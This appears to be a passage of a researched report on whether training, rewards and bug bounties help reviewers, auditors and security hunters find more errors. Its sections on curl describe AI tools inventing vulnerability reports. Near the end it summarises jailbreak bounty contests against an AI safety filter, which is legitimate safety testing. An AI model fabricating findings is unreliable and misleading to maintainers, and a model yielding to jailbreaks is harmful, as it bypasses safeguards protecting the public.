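Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, and this effect lasted. The self-taught group rejected the third paper 91% of the time, compared with 74% for untrained reviewers, a gap as large as on the second paper. All three papers deserved rejection, so these were better verdicts. But because the trial included no sound papers, it cannot show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher.

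The trial's rejection rates could mean that training made reviewers better at telling bad papers from sound ones, or only that it made them more willing to reject any paper. Suppose untrained reviewers, who rejected 76% of the bad papers, would also wrongly reject 20% of sound ones. Their sensitivity (d') would then be about 1.55. If training only lowered their threshold for rejection, d' would stay the same, and reviewers who rejected 92% of bad papers would also reject about 44% of sound ones. If training instead made them better at telling the two apart, they could reject 92% of bad papers and still wrongly reject only 20% of sound ones.

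The error counts are some evidence that reviewers became more skilled, since even a harsh reviewer has to name a specific fault to get credit for it. But reviewers sometimes notice a fault and leave it out, so training could also have raised the counts by making them readier to report what they noticed. The researchers counted only planted errors, so nobody knows how often trained reviewers criticized something that was right. Rejections stayed higher while the advantage in errors found shrank, which suggests that the training worked at least partly by making reviewers readier to object.

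### What other trials of reviewer training add

Cochrane reviewed ten randomized trials in 2023 and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of peer review. It had little confidence in most of the evidence because most of the trials left out important information and included too few reviewers.

That verdict is mainly about outcomes other than error detection. Cochrane bases its estimate for detection on the *BMJ* trial alone and describes the result as a slight improvement. Other trials measured how highly editors rated the reviews or how closely reviewers agreed, and two were the email-reminder trials, which hardly count as training.

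Editors' ratings can miss an improvement in error detection. On the second paper in the *BMJ* trial, the self-taught group found almost 50% more errors than the untrained group. Yet editors rated their reviews only 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Five other trials, with 258 reviewers in total, found no improvement in ratings of review quality. These trials make a large effect on reviewing in general unlikely, but they don't rule out that training helps reviewers find one more error out of nine.

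Schroter and colleagues suggested that longer training might do more, since earlier studies had found that people with extended training in statistics and epidemiology reviewed better. But people who choose such training may differ in other ways. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports a randomized trial of a longer program at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal paired some new reviewers with a strong senior reviewer, with whom they discussed each of their first three reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled results from mentoring at that journal, the *BMJ* course and other kinds of training, and found no overall effect on review quality, although results varied considerably between trials.

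*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (2026) evaluates a much longer course, in which 80 doctoral students in Berlin spent about 18 weeks attending lectures and reviewing real *BMJ* submissions with experienced mentors. *BMJ* editors rated the students' reviews from before and after the course. Because the evaluation compared the same students at two points and relied on ratings, it can't establish how many more errors such a course helps reviewers catch.

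### Measuring an auditor's skepticism

Auditors have more reason than peer reviewers to practice doubting, because auditing standards require professional skepticism, a questioning attitude toward what a client's managers say and show. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, explain that researchers disagree about what skepticism means. Some treat it as a personality trait. Others look at judgments, and consider auditors more skeptical when they think the accounts are more likely to be wrong. Others look at actions, mainly how much evidence an auditor demands before accepting the accounts.

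An auditor may be skeptical enough to judge a risk to be high and still not follow it up, for instance because supervisors sometimes punish people whose suspicions come to nothing. Li, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Inheriting versus Developing Data Analytic Tests*, propose another reason. Auditors who take over a data test built by someone else may feel less ownership of it, and so do less when it turns up a warning sign of fraud.

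On the usual measures of skeptical judgment and action, more suspicion also counts as better, so an auditor who suspected every company equally would be rated extremely skeptical.

The best-known measure of professional skepticism is the Hurtt scale, which the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. People rate how far they agree with 30 statements about themselves, and their answers add up to a score. The scale does not test whether they can find errors. The statements cover six characteristics: a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgment, a desire for knowledge, interest in why people behave as they do, self-esteem, and autonomy. Self-esteem and autonomy are included because an auditor may have to stand by a doubt when a client objects.

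Evidence that skeptical people are better checkers is mixed. A research review published by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, describes a study in which more skeptical auditors found more inconsistencies in audit documents. It also describes an experiment that distinguished two kinds of skepticism, neutrality (assuming nothing about managers' honesty) and presumptive doubt (assuming they may be dishonest). Presumptive doubt better predicted how skeptical auditors' judgments were. We would expect this if presumptive doubt is a low threshold for suspecting a problem, and the result does not show that those judgments were more accurate.

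Real audits raise the same problem. The American Accounting Association summarizes a study of 136 Belgian audit partners and 19,200 yearly reports on companies in financial distress. Highly skeptical partners warned that a company might not survive about 28% of the time, compared with about 25% for other partners. The extra warnings are an improvement only if they mostly went to companies in real danger, and the summary doesn't include a count of false alarms.

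### Telling auditors to doubt more

Some international audit firms have used the Hurtt scale in training, telling junior staff their scores and urging low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants completed the scale and, one week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's account of what it owed did not match the client's records. The researchers varied whether participants learned their score and whether they were prompted to be more skeptical.

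The full practice made participants check more and judge the cases more accurately than a control group. When the researchers separated its parts, learning the score led to more checking but no better judgment, while the prompt improved judgment without adding work. The score did not predict how skeptically participants behaved, so learning it may have misled them about themselves. These results support keeping the prompt and dropping the score. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a later version of the paper found that the practice may help people with low scores but have unintended consequences for those with high ones.

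The prompt's benefit is some of the better evidence for training in attitude, because the researchers scored how accurate participants' judgments were, not just how suspicious. If the prompt had only lowered participants' threshold for suspicion, they would probably also have checked more. But the experiment used only two cases, and the researchers report accuracy without a separate false-alarm rate.

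Other appeals to attitude have had mixed results. In one experiment described by IFAC, audit managers identified fraud risks more effectively and efficiently when the partner in charge had stressed skepticism. In another, a prompt helped auditors notice a warning sign only if they already considered the risk of fraud high. This is a serious limitation, because auditors who think the client is honest need the prompt most. IFAC's review of research from 2013 to 2015 found few studies of training in skepticism. The profession still relies on such training, and the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of the Auditor* (2025) recommends guides and practice scenarios for cultivating a questioning mindset.

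### Teaching auditors how fraud works

Most auditors have little or no direct experience of fraud, so they may not recognize its signs however skeptical they are. In *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, Lloyd Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012) gave 369 experienced auditors a complex simulated audit with 15 planted warning signs. Of these auditors, 143 had attended a 30-minute session on fraud risk, and the other 226 had spent the time learning about companies' internal controls. The auditors with fraud training identified significantly more of the warning signs. The reported result does not include harmless details that auditors wrongly marked as suspicious.

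In 2014 Bentley University concluded that James Hunton, one of this study's three authors, had committed research misconduct in two other papers, and journals later retracted more than 30 of his articles. This is another reason not to rely on the study, and the large benefit reported for such brief training needs confirmation from other researchers.

The evidence for longer training is more trustworthy. *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism* (Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor, 2011) followed students through a course on detecting financial fraud. The researchers tested them on the first day, on the last day and seven months later, and compared them with students who had taken only ordinary auditing courses and with a panel of fraud experts. The test used a case about a company that had set aside unusually little money to cover customers who would not pay, which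 can be a way of inflating profits.

After the fraud course, students rated the risk of fraud higher than they had before and higher than the other students did. Once they had also seen a list of possible warning signs, their ratings did not differ significantly from the experts'. The effect was still there seven months later. These results compare well with those of the one-day *BMJ* workshop, but the fraud course was much longer, and students who enroll in such a course may be more interested in the subject.

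Carpenter and colleagues did not count false alarms, but comparing the students with the expert panel provides a partial check. Trained students generally considered the warning signs more relevant than the experts did, while untrained students considered them less relevant. The course therefore seems to have somewhat overcorrected the students' complacency. Testing them on a company without fraud would have shown whether they had also become suspicious of honest accounts.

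Another approach is to teach people to reason about an oddity without assuming it is fraud. Auditors often compare a company's figures with what they would expect and then try to explain any large difference. Junior auditors do this less well than managers and partners. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) taught some junior auditors to think of many possible explanations and then eliminate those that could not be right. Others learned only the first step, and a control group learned neither.

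Auditors who learned only to generate explanations came up with more and better ones. Those who also learned to rule out bad explanations did better still, and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it. This is harder to achieve through suspicion alone, because an auditor who suspects everything still has to pick the right cause. The experiment does not give a false-alarm rate, but learning to rule out explanations directly trains people to discard bad suspicions.

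Thinking about a fraudster's aims may help in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more fraud risks when prompted to connect warning signs and unusual figures with what the company's managers were trying to achieve. An auditor who sees that managers are under pressure to meet a profit target can decide where to look by working out how they might inflate sales.

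Knowledge of fraud can still come with excessive suspicion. Enget (2015), in *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments*, gave 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals one case with fraud and one without. People with a professional certificate in fraud detection were good at assessing the risk of fraud but no better at changing the audit plan to deal with it, and on average they planned more work than the case required. Experience of working on fraud was associated with more effective changes to the plan.

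The study compared 50 people who had chosen different careers, so it cannot show that studying for the certificate caused the extra work. Over-auditing is also not quite the same as a false alarm, since an auditor may do unnecessary work without concluding that anything is wrong. But unlike most of the other studies, Enget's included a case without fraud, and needless work is one of the main harms of excessive suspicion.

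### One cue for experienced auditors

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from an experiment that gave auditors a few sentences of advice. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged four companies from their financial statements and their chief executives' answers to financial analysts' questions. About half the companies were later linked to fraud, and the auditors knew to expect this.

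A random half of the auditors learned that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception. The instruction did not explain how to recognize the discomfort. The table gives the results, with sensitivity calculated from the two rates.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies judged fraudulent | 43% | 70% |
| Sound companies judged fraudulent | 17% | 28% |
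| d' | 0.78 | 1.11 |

The cue seems to have lowered the auditors' threshold for flagging a problem. It may also have increased their sensitivity (d'), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The rise in false alarms was not statistically significant, but each rate is based on only about 30 judgments, so neither is precise.

The auditors' notes also suggest that the cue did more than make them suspicious. Auditors with the cue wrote more than those without it about possible warning signs in fraudulent companies, an average of 361 characters compared with 255, but the two groups wrote almost the same amount about sound companies, 169 and 170 characters. Auditors with the cue were also better at picking out the specific sentences related to the fraud.

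However, the test favored the cue. Hobson and colleagues chose eight of the ten companies partly because earlier voice analysis had found more signs of discomfort in the fraudulent executives than in the honest ones. The cue might help less with executives who show little discomfort when they lie. A test of a checklist has a similar bias if the checklist and the planted errors come from the same source.

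Fraud is much less common in ordinary auditing, so the cue would also produce more false alarms there for each extra fraud caught. If one company in 100 were fraudulent and the rates in the table stayed the same, there would be about 40 extra false alarms for each extra fraud caught. Auditors who knew that fraud was rare would probably be more cautious about raising alarms, so the real number could be lower. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge the possible trade-off, but argue that extra work on a sound company is not entirely wasted because it gives the auditor better grounds for approving the accounts.

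### Is it better to teach attitude or knowledge?

No experiment in this group compares equal amounts of training in attitude and in knowledge, but the results suggest that the better choice depends on why a checker is missing errors.

Experienced auditors may recognize signs of fraud but have learned to explain them away. A false accusation can damage their relationship with a client, and they get little reward for a correct one. Hobson and colleagues think the cue worked by making the signs harder to dismiss. Auditing students who received the same cue did no better than chance, according to the University of Illinois, where two of the researchers worked. One of them, Mark Peecher, added that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none. Telling them to be more suspicious could make their judgments less accurate.

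*The Invisible Fraud* describes an experiment on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. Senior audit associates often overlooked visible signs of fraud in the documents they were checking, but they missed fewer when primed beforehand. Programmers made a similar gain when asked to look for security flaws. The reported benefit for auditors was in noticing signs of fraud, so it doesn't show whether priming also led them to question innocent documents.

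Checkers who don't know what an error looks like need knowledge, and the training in generating and eliminating explanations is the most promising example of how to provide it. But people do not always manage to apply what they learn to the task. Hobson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which senior accountants tried to detect lies in role-played interviews with clients. The accountants did poorly, and training did not improve their accuracy.

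## Do bonuses and bug bounties turn up more errors?

Checkers who know what an error looks like may still miss it, because a careful search takes time and they often gain nothing from it. Institutions can reward their existing checkers, as an audit firm does when it praises an auditor for following up a doubt, or they can offer a bug bounty, a standing promise to pay any outsider who reports a valid fault.

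Bug bounties have a better record than rewards for assigned checkers. Outsiders found about a quarter of the security flaws that the makers of two web browsers fixed over three years, and Google received more reports of the most serious flaws after it tripled its top reward. Rewards for assigned checkers have had mixed results. Higher pay can make people work longer without making them much more accurate, and one reward for auditors seems to have backfired. But bounties also take staff time, because somebody has to read every report, including the wrong ones. In 2025 and 2026, AI made reports so easy to write that several programs cut back or closed.

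### Why auditors lose by following up a doubt

Most oddities in a company's accounts have innocent explanations, so an auditor who investigates one will usually spend extra hours, annoy the client and find nothing. In an early version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer call this "costly skepticism", meaning an inquiry that was reasonable given what the auditor knew but that incurred costs and uncovered no misstatement. They cite a study of 160 samples from 51 audits, nearly 60% of which contained no misstatement. About a quarter of the auditors in their own first experiment had never found a misstatement large enough to matter.

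Audit firms discourage such inquiries by judging junior auditors largely on whether they finish within the budgeted hours. Earlier research by Brazel and others found that supervisors penalized auditors for costly inquiries that uncovered no misstatement, even when they agreed the inquiries were appropriate. Auditors who got the supervisor's approval beforehand still earned no reward. Supervisors did reward inquiries that uncovered a misstatement, but auditors can't know in advance which ones will, so they have good reason to act only on strong suspicions.

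### Rewarding inquiries that find nothing

One remedy is to reward auditors for reasonable inquiries whatever they turn up. Brazel and colleagues tested this with 112 auditors from an international firm. Each auditor read a scenario in which, earlier in the same audit, they had looked into a client's changed assumptions about how long its equipment would last, found nothing wrong, irritated the client and gone over budget. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations". The other half read that it was rated "Met Expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward.

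All the auditors then examined the same client's sales. Reported sales had grown by 9%, but other measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the auditor's group. The researchers recorded whether each auditor wanted more work done before accepting the sales figure.

Rewarded and unrewarded auditors asked for more work about equally often overall, but only the unrewarded auditors asked more often when the mismatch was worse. Among them, 35% wanted more work when the mismatch was slight and 70% did when it was severe. Rewarded auditors asked at about the same rate however bad the mismatch was, and only 44% did so in the severe case. They had noticed the problem, since they rated the severe figures as inconsistent with the client's account, but they were also less willing than unrewarded auditors to tell their manager. If the result is real, the reward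 stopped auditors from adjusting their actions to the strength of the evidence, which is worse than making them require stronger evidence before acting.

Brazel and colleagues think the rewarded auditors chose to stop after a good evaluation rather than risk a worse one. They expected the manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they would have rated it themselves, which suggests they saw the good evaluation as luck. Those who thought such evaluations would lift them above their peers were also less likely to investigate further.

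This evidence is fairly thin because each of the six groups had only about 18 auditors, so the gap between 44% and 70% could be due to chance. *Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021), from North Carolina State University, where Brazel works, states the result more strongly, reporting that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on warning signs. The early version of the paper found no such difference overall. Its argument that rewards backfire depends on the severe condition and on a statistical analysis of the auditors' motives.

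Two further experiments suggest the reward failed because it came as a surprise. In the second, 36 practicing auditors responded much as those in the first experiment had, but among 52 graduate students in accounting, those who received the reward were more likely to follow up warning signs. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job not to trust such rewards. That is plausible, but students also differ from auditors in other ways, such as how much they know about budgets and clients.

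In the third experiment, researchers told half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This increased investigations more, so a dependable reward may work better than an unexpected one. But the experiment included no practicing auditors, the group for whom the reward had failed, so it doesn't show whether a promise of support would persuade someone who has for years seen colleagues marked down. Every case in these experiments also contained a warning sign, so none directly tested false alarms, though the first came closest with its slight mismatch.

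Firms can offer dependable rewards only if their supervisors will give them. In a 2024 follow-up, described in NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors*, 127 supervising auditors evaluated a junior colleague who had investigated a real warning sign and found an innocent explanation. Of the 19 supervisor characteristics tested, three went with a better evaluation. Supervisors rated the colleague higher if they tended to suspend judgment, had been rewarded for skepticism themselves, or had worked in teams that encouraged questions. With 19 characteristics, about one would pass the usual statistical test by luck. A survey also can't show that changing a firm's culture would change how its supervisors behave.

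### Do higher stakes make people more accurate?

Money can make checkers try harder, but this helps only if they were missing errors for lack of effort. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped mainly in tasks where extra effort improves the outcome, such as remembering items or doing routine clerical work. It did little for people who didn't know how to solve the problem, and sometimes made them do worse.

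Much larger sums don't seem to change this. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, including some that require considering how common something is. For correct answers, some students earned nothing, some earned the usual laboratory payment and some could earn a very large amount. The largest payment made students spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which pay had no effect on whether people worked out a hidden rule for sorting objects.

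None of these people were checking someone else's work, but checking includes both kinds of task. Comparing every figure in a table with the text takes patience, which a bonus might well increase. Recognizing that a researcher has used the wrong statistical test requires knowledge, and the programmer who thought the weak MD5 algorithm was a good choice would probably have approved it regardless of pay.

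A bonus can also change what a checker is willing to report. If a journal paid reviewers for each error they reported and deducted nothing for mistaken complaints, reviewers would earn the most by reporting everything they doubted. To reward accuracy, the journal would have to check which complaints were right, which might take as long as the review.

### Paying journal referees

The main trials of paying referees avoided this difficulty by paying for the review itself. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* and offered some of them $100 to submit their report within four weeks. These referees submitted faster than those who had the same deadline but no payment, and the quality of their reports changed little or not at all.

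*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested a $250 payment for reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*. About half of invited reviewers completed a review when the journal offered the money, compared with about 42% when it did not. The paid reviews arrived roughly a day sooner, and the editors saw no difference in quality.

Both trials measured review quality, but neither planted errors in the manuscripts. Editors' ratings are a poor substitute, since they barely reflected the extra errors that trained *BMJ* reviewers found. The referees also earned the same for a careless review as for a careful one, so they had no financial reason to look harder. The trials show that payment can get journals more reviews sooner. They don't show whether paying referees for the errors they find would lead them to find more.

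### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty pays people for the flaws they find, and anyone who thinks they can find one may try. A company publishes a list of the systems that outsiders may test and the most it will pay for each type of flaw. It doesn't have to work out who is good at the job, because people with the right skills have the most to gain from taking part.

When a hunter reports a possible flaw, the company's staff triage the report, meaning they decide whether it is valid and how serious the flaw is. At Google, security engineers assess the quality of the report and the likely harm, pass real problems to the teams responsible and merge duplicates. Most reports don't lead to a bug that needs fixing. Hunters aren't paid for searches that find nothing, and programs normally pay only the first person to report a given flaw, which gives hunters a reason to report quickly.

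With a bounty, it is therefore the hunter's time that is lost in a fruitless search, not the company's. An auditor who investigates a client that turns out to be honest uses the firm's hours and may get a worse evaluation. A bounty hunter who finds nothing in one product can try another without the first company knowing.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each average in the table is the total cost divided by the number of bounties.

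| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of fixed security flaws that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

Finifter and colleagues judged the Chrome and Firefox bounty programs cost-effective compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Sridhar and Ng (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a large dataset from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, although Ng worked there. Most people who earned a reward from Chrome or Firefox earned only one, so the programs drew on many people whom a company would have struggled to find and hire.

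Chrome's bug bounty usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward, while Firefox's paid a fixed amount. Chrome's turned up over two and a half times as many flaws for about the same money. But the browsers also differ in design, and Firefox had far more flaws of the most serious kind, so the comparison can't show which payment scheme works better.

The 28% and 24% leave out the flaws nobody found, so they are not detection rates either. The companies' own testing might also have turned up some of the flaws hunters reported.

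### Why the finds slow down

Hunters find the easy flaws first. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to

1 / t^0.4

where t is the time since the program began. By this formula, a program in its tenth week gets about 40% as many finds as in its first, and after a year it gets about a fifth as many. This is an average pattern. Twitter's program, for instance, produced flaws at an almost constant rate.

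Bug bounty rewards rise as flaws get harder to find, but not by enough to keep an individual hunter interested in one program. Maillart and colleagues estimated that as the number of finds in a program rises, a hunter's chance of reaching that number falls faster than the total reward grows. They put the expected payoff at the tenth find at about a third of the payoff at the first. Hunters do better by switching programs, and existing programs received fewer reports in months when new ones opened.

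Each bug hunter seems to find the errors their particular skills can reveal and then run out. A company can respond by attracting new hunters. In the data, a program with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds, so extra hunters didn't appear to reduce one another's finds. That estimate may overstate the benefit of recruiting, since hunters are also drawn to programs with plenty to find.

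### What happened when Google raised its rewards

A company can also pay more, as Google did in July 2024 when it raised the rewards in its main bounty program. Those rewards had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools for bug hunting became popular in 2025.

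| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid vulnerabilities per month | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Average reward per vulnerability | $1,507 | $4,175 | +177% |
| Vulnerabilities of high or critical severity per month | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% |
| Reports of exceptional merit per month | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% |

The overall response to higher rewards was weak. The number of vulnerabilities rose 37% while the average reward rose 177%. That gives an elasticity (the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price) of about 0.2, so doubling the average reward would go with about 20% more vulnerabilities.

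The response was much stronger for the most sensitive systems, where the posted rewards had risen most. Based on the shares that Wang and colleagues report, the number of valid flaws found in these systems rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. Moderately sensitive systems made up a smaller share of the finds than before. Higher rewards seem to have had more effect on where people searched than on how much they found in total.

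The money didn't attract more newcomers than usual, but a few of them were very productive. Experienced hunters also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find bugs by chance or hunt as a hobby, and that a small number of professionals respond to prices.

Nobody assigned the higher rewards at random, so something else may have caused part of the increase. Two Google programs whose rewards had not changed showed no significant rise. Wang and colleagues found a sudden jump in July 2024 for the most sensitive systems, but no clear jump in the total. The overall increase disappeared when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, although the increase in valuable flaws remained.

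Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each extra find was expensive. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. The increase works out to around $11,500 for each additional vulnerability, because Google also paid more for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. The expense may still be worthwhile if the extra finds include a way into systems that billions of people use. But the study covered only valid vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show whether higher rewards also brought in more worthless reports.

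### Why a bounty needs a cheap test

Someone who sends in a wrong report usually loses only the time it took to write. Sending a report is therefore worthwhile whenever

chance that it is valid × reward > cost of writing it

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a report takes $50 worth of work. A hunter who cares only about money will send any report with more than a 5% chance of being valid. If an AI system cuts the cost to $1, that threshold falls to 0.1%, even though the reward and the hunter's skill haven't changed.

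The staff who read the reports have to spend time on these false alarms. A bounty makes sense only if checking a claim takes much less work than finding the flaw. This is often true of software, because a hunter can supply a short program that triggers the flaw and the staff can run it. A reviewer who objects that a study's control group was unsuitable has no comparable test to supply.

Checking reports can be slow even in software. In 2025, the security team of curl, a free program for transferring data, consisted of seven experienced developers. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that the team was receiving three or four reports a week, most of which didn't identify a security problem. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several members of the team. Such a team has to assess about seven reports to find one real vulnerability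 if 15% are valid, or 20 if only 5% are.

### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Curl's bug bounty began in 2019 and worked well for about five years. By the time it closed, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and helps lead it, wrote on the daniel.haxx.se blog that more than 15% of reports used to be valid. In 2025 that share fell below 5%. Many reports described flaws that an AI system had made up, and the senders often argued at length when the team rejected their reports.

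Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send invented ones. It had tried other remedies first. According to LWN, curl added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, while public shaming helped somewhat.

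At first, fewer reports came in. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to another site, so the drop might have had little to do with money. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without offering bounties, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. The table draws on Stenberg's posts, including *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| | Did curl pay? | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
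|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The curl project was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed was at least three times as high, so it was getting valid vulnerability reports at six or more times the 2025 rate while paying nothing for them. Nearly all the reports still involved AI, but the tools had improved. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Reporters now often supplied a working demonstration of the flaw. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of the job, but now took a prompt or two.

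Payment explains less of curl's trouble with bad reports than it seemed to in January. Stenberg suspected that money had attracted them, and it probably attracted some. But other open-source projects that paid bounties on HackerOne, such as Ruby and Rails, had no similar rise in 2025. curl's share of valid reports later recovered, but by then curl had stopped paying, had changed sites twice and was receiving reports from people with better AI tools. One project's history isn't enough to separate these causes, though better tools are the most likely reason for the rise in valid reports.

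The new reports are harder to manage than the invented ones because the team can't dismiss them. In October 2026, Stenberg's weekly update described a stretch of about ten new reports a day, many of them about real but trivial faults. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complained about AI models that combine options in ways nobody is likely to use. The curl team now asks people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws, a risk the team accepted because it could no longer keep up.

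One batch of reports shows how far the false-alarm count depends on what a program is looking for. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported how the team classified them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
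| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 40 are false alarms for a program that pays only for vulnerabilities, but only four are for a team that wants to fix every bug. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. The curl project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed.

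### Did other bounties have the same trouble?

Low-quality reports remain a problem in some programs. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes this to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, likewise describes reviewers overwhelmed by invalid reports. Google's program was one of two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison because its rewards had not gone up in 2024, so a program can evidently attract many invalid reports without raising its rewards.

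*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an article by a vice president of HackerOne, which works with many bounty programs, reports that the third quarter of 2026 brought more submissions than any previous quarter and that the proportion of useful ones was improving. HackerOne earns its money from bounties, so it has an interest in reporting this, but curl's figures for the spring suggest the same trend. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how bounty platforms now vet reporters more strictly and use AI to filter submissions. If AI can also test claims with little effort, bounties may become practical again for programs that have had to cut back.

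Fixing flaws is now a bottleneck as well as triage. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for rewards at curl and other projects, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. The software project Node.js also paused its bounty because it had lost its funding. When volunteers already have more confirmed flaws than they can fix, paying for another one does little to improve the product.

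### Bounties for errors in papers and AI models

In 2024, Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern started a bug bounty program for science called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), which pays people to look for errors in influential published papers. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the review and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors must agree to take part, and they receive a smaller payment that increases if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

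ERROR is closer to a bonus for an assigned checker than to an open bounty. It selects the reviewers, which avoids a flood of reports from strangers, and it pays a basic fee even if a careful reviewer finds nothing. Auditors seem to lack that kind of dependable reward. But the program also gives up the large, varied crowd that makes software bounties productive. Authors can refuse a review if they fear what the reviewer might find, so the number of errors the program uncovers can't be used to estimate how many there are in published research generally.

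Several companies also offer bounties for faults in AI models. One common target is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. In the first of two tests of a safety filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get a model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Together, the 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. That version of the filter also blocked many harmless questions, which explains some of its success.

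Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for about a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four completed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That averages about $15 per hour across all participants, but almost all of them earned nothing.

A bounty needs an easy way to check claims, and these contests had one. Anthropic had chosen the forbidden questions in advance, so it could check whether the model's replies gave the information it was supposed to withhold. Paying fairly for reports of subtle mistakes in a model's medical or legal answers is harder, because the company may need an expert to verify them.

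## Does appointing a devil's advocate help?

Appointing a devil's advocate is meant to make objecting less awkward by making it someone's job. The role is intended for cases where someone has already seen the problem but is keeping quiet about it. Paying people to search harder doesn't help in those cases.

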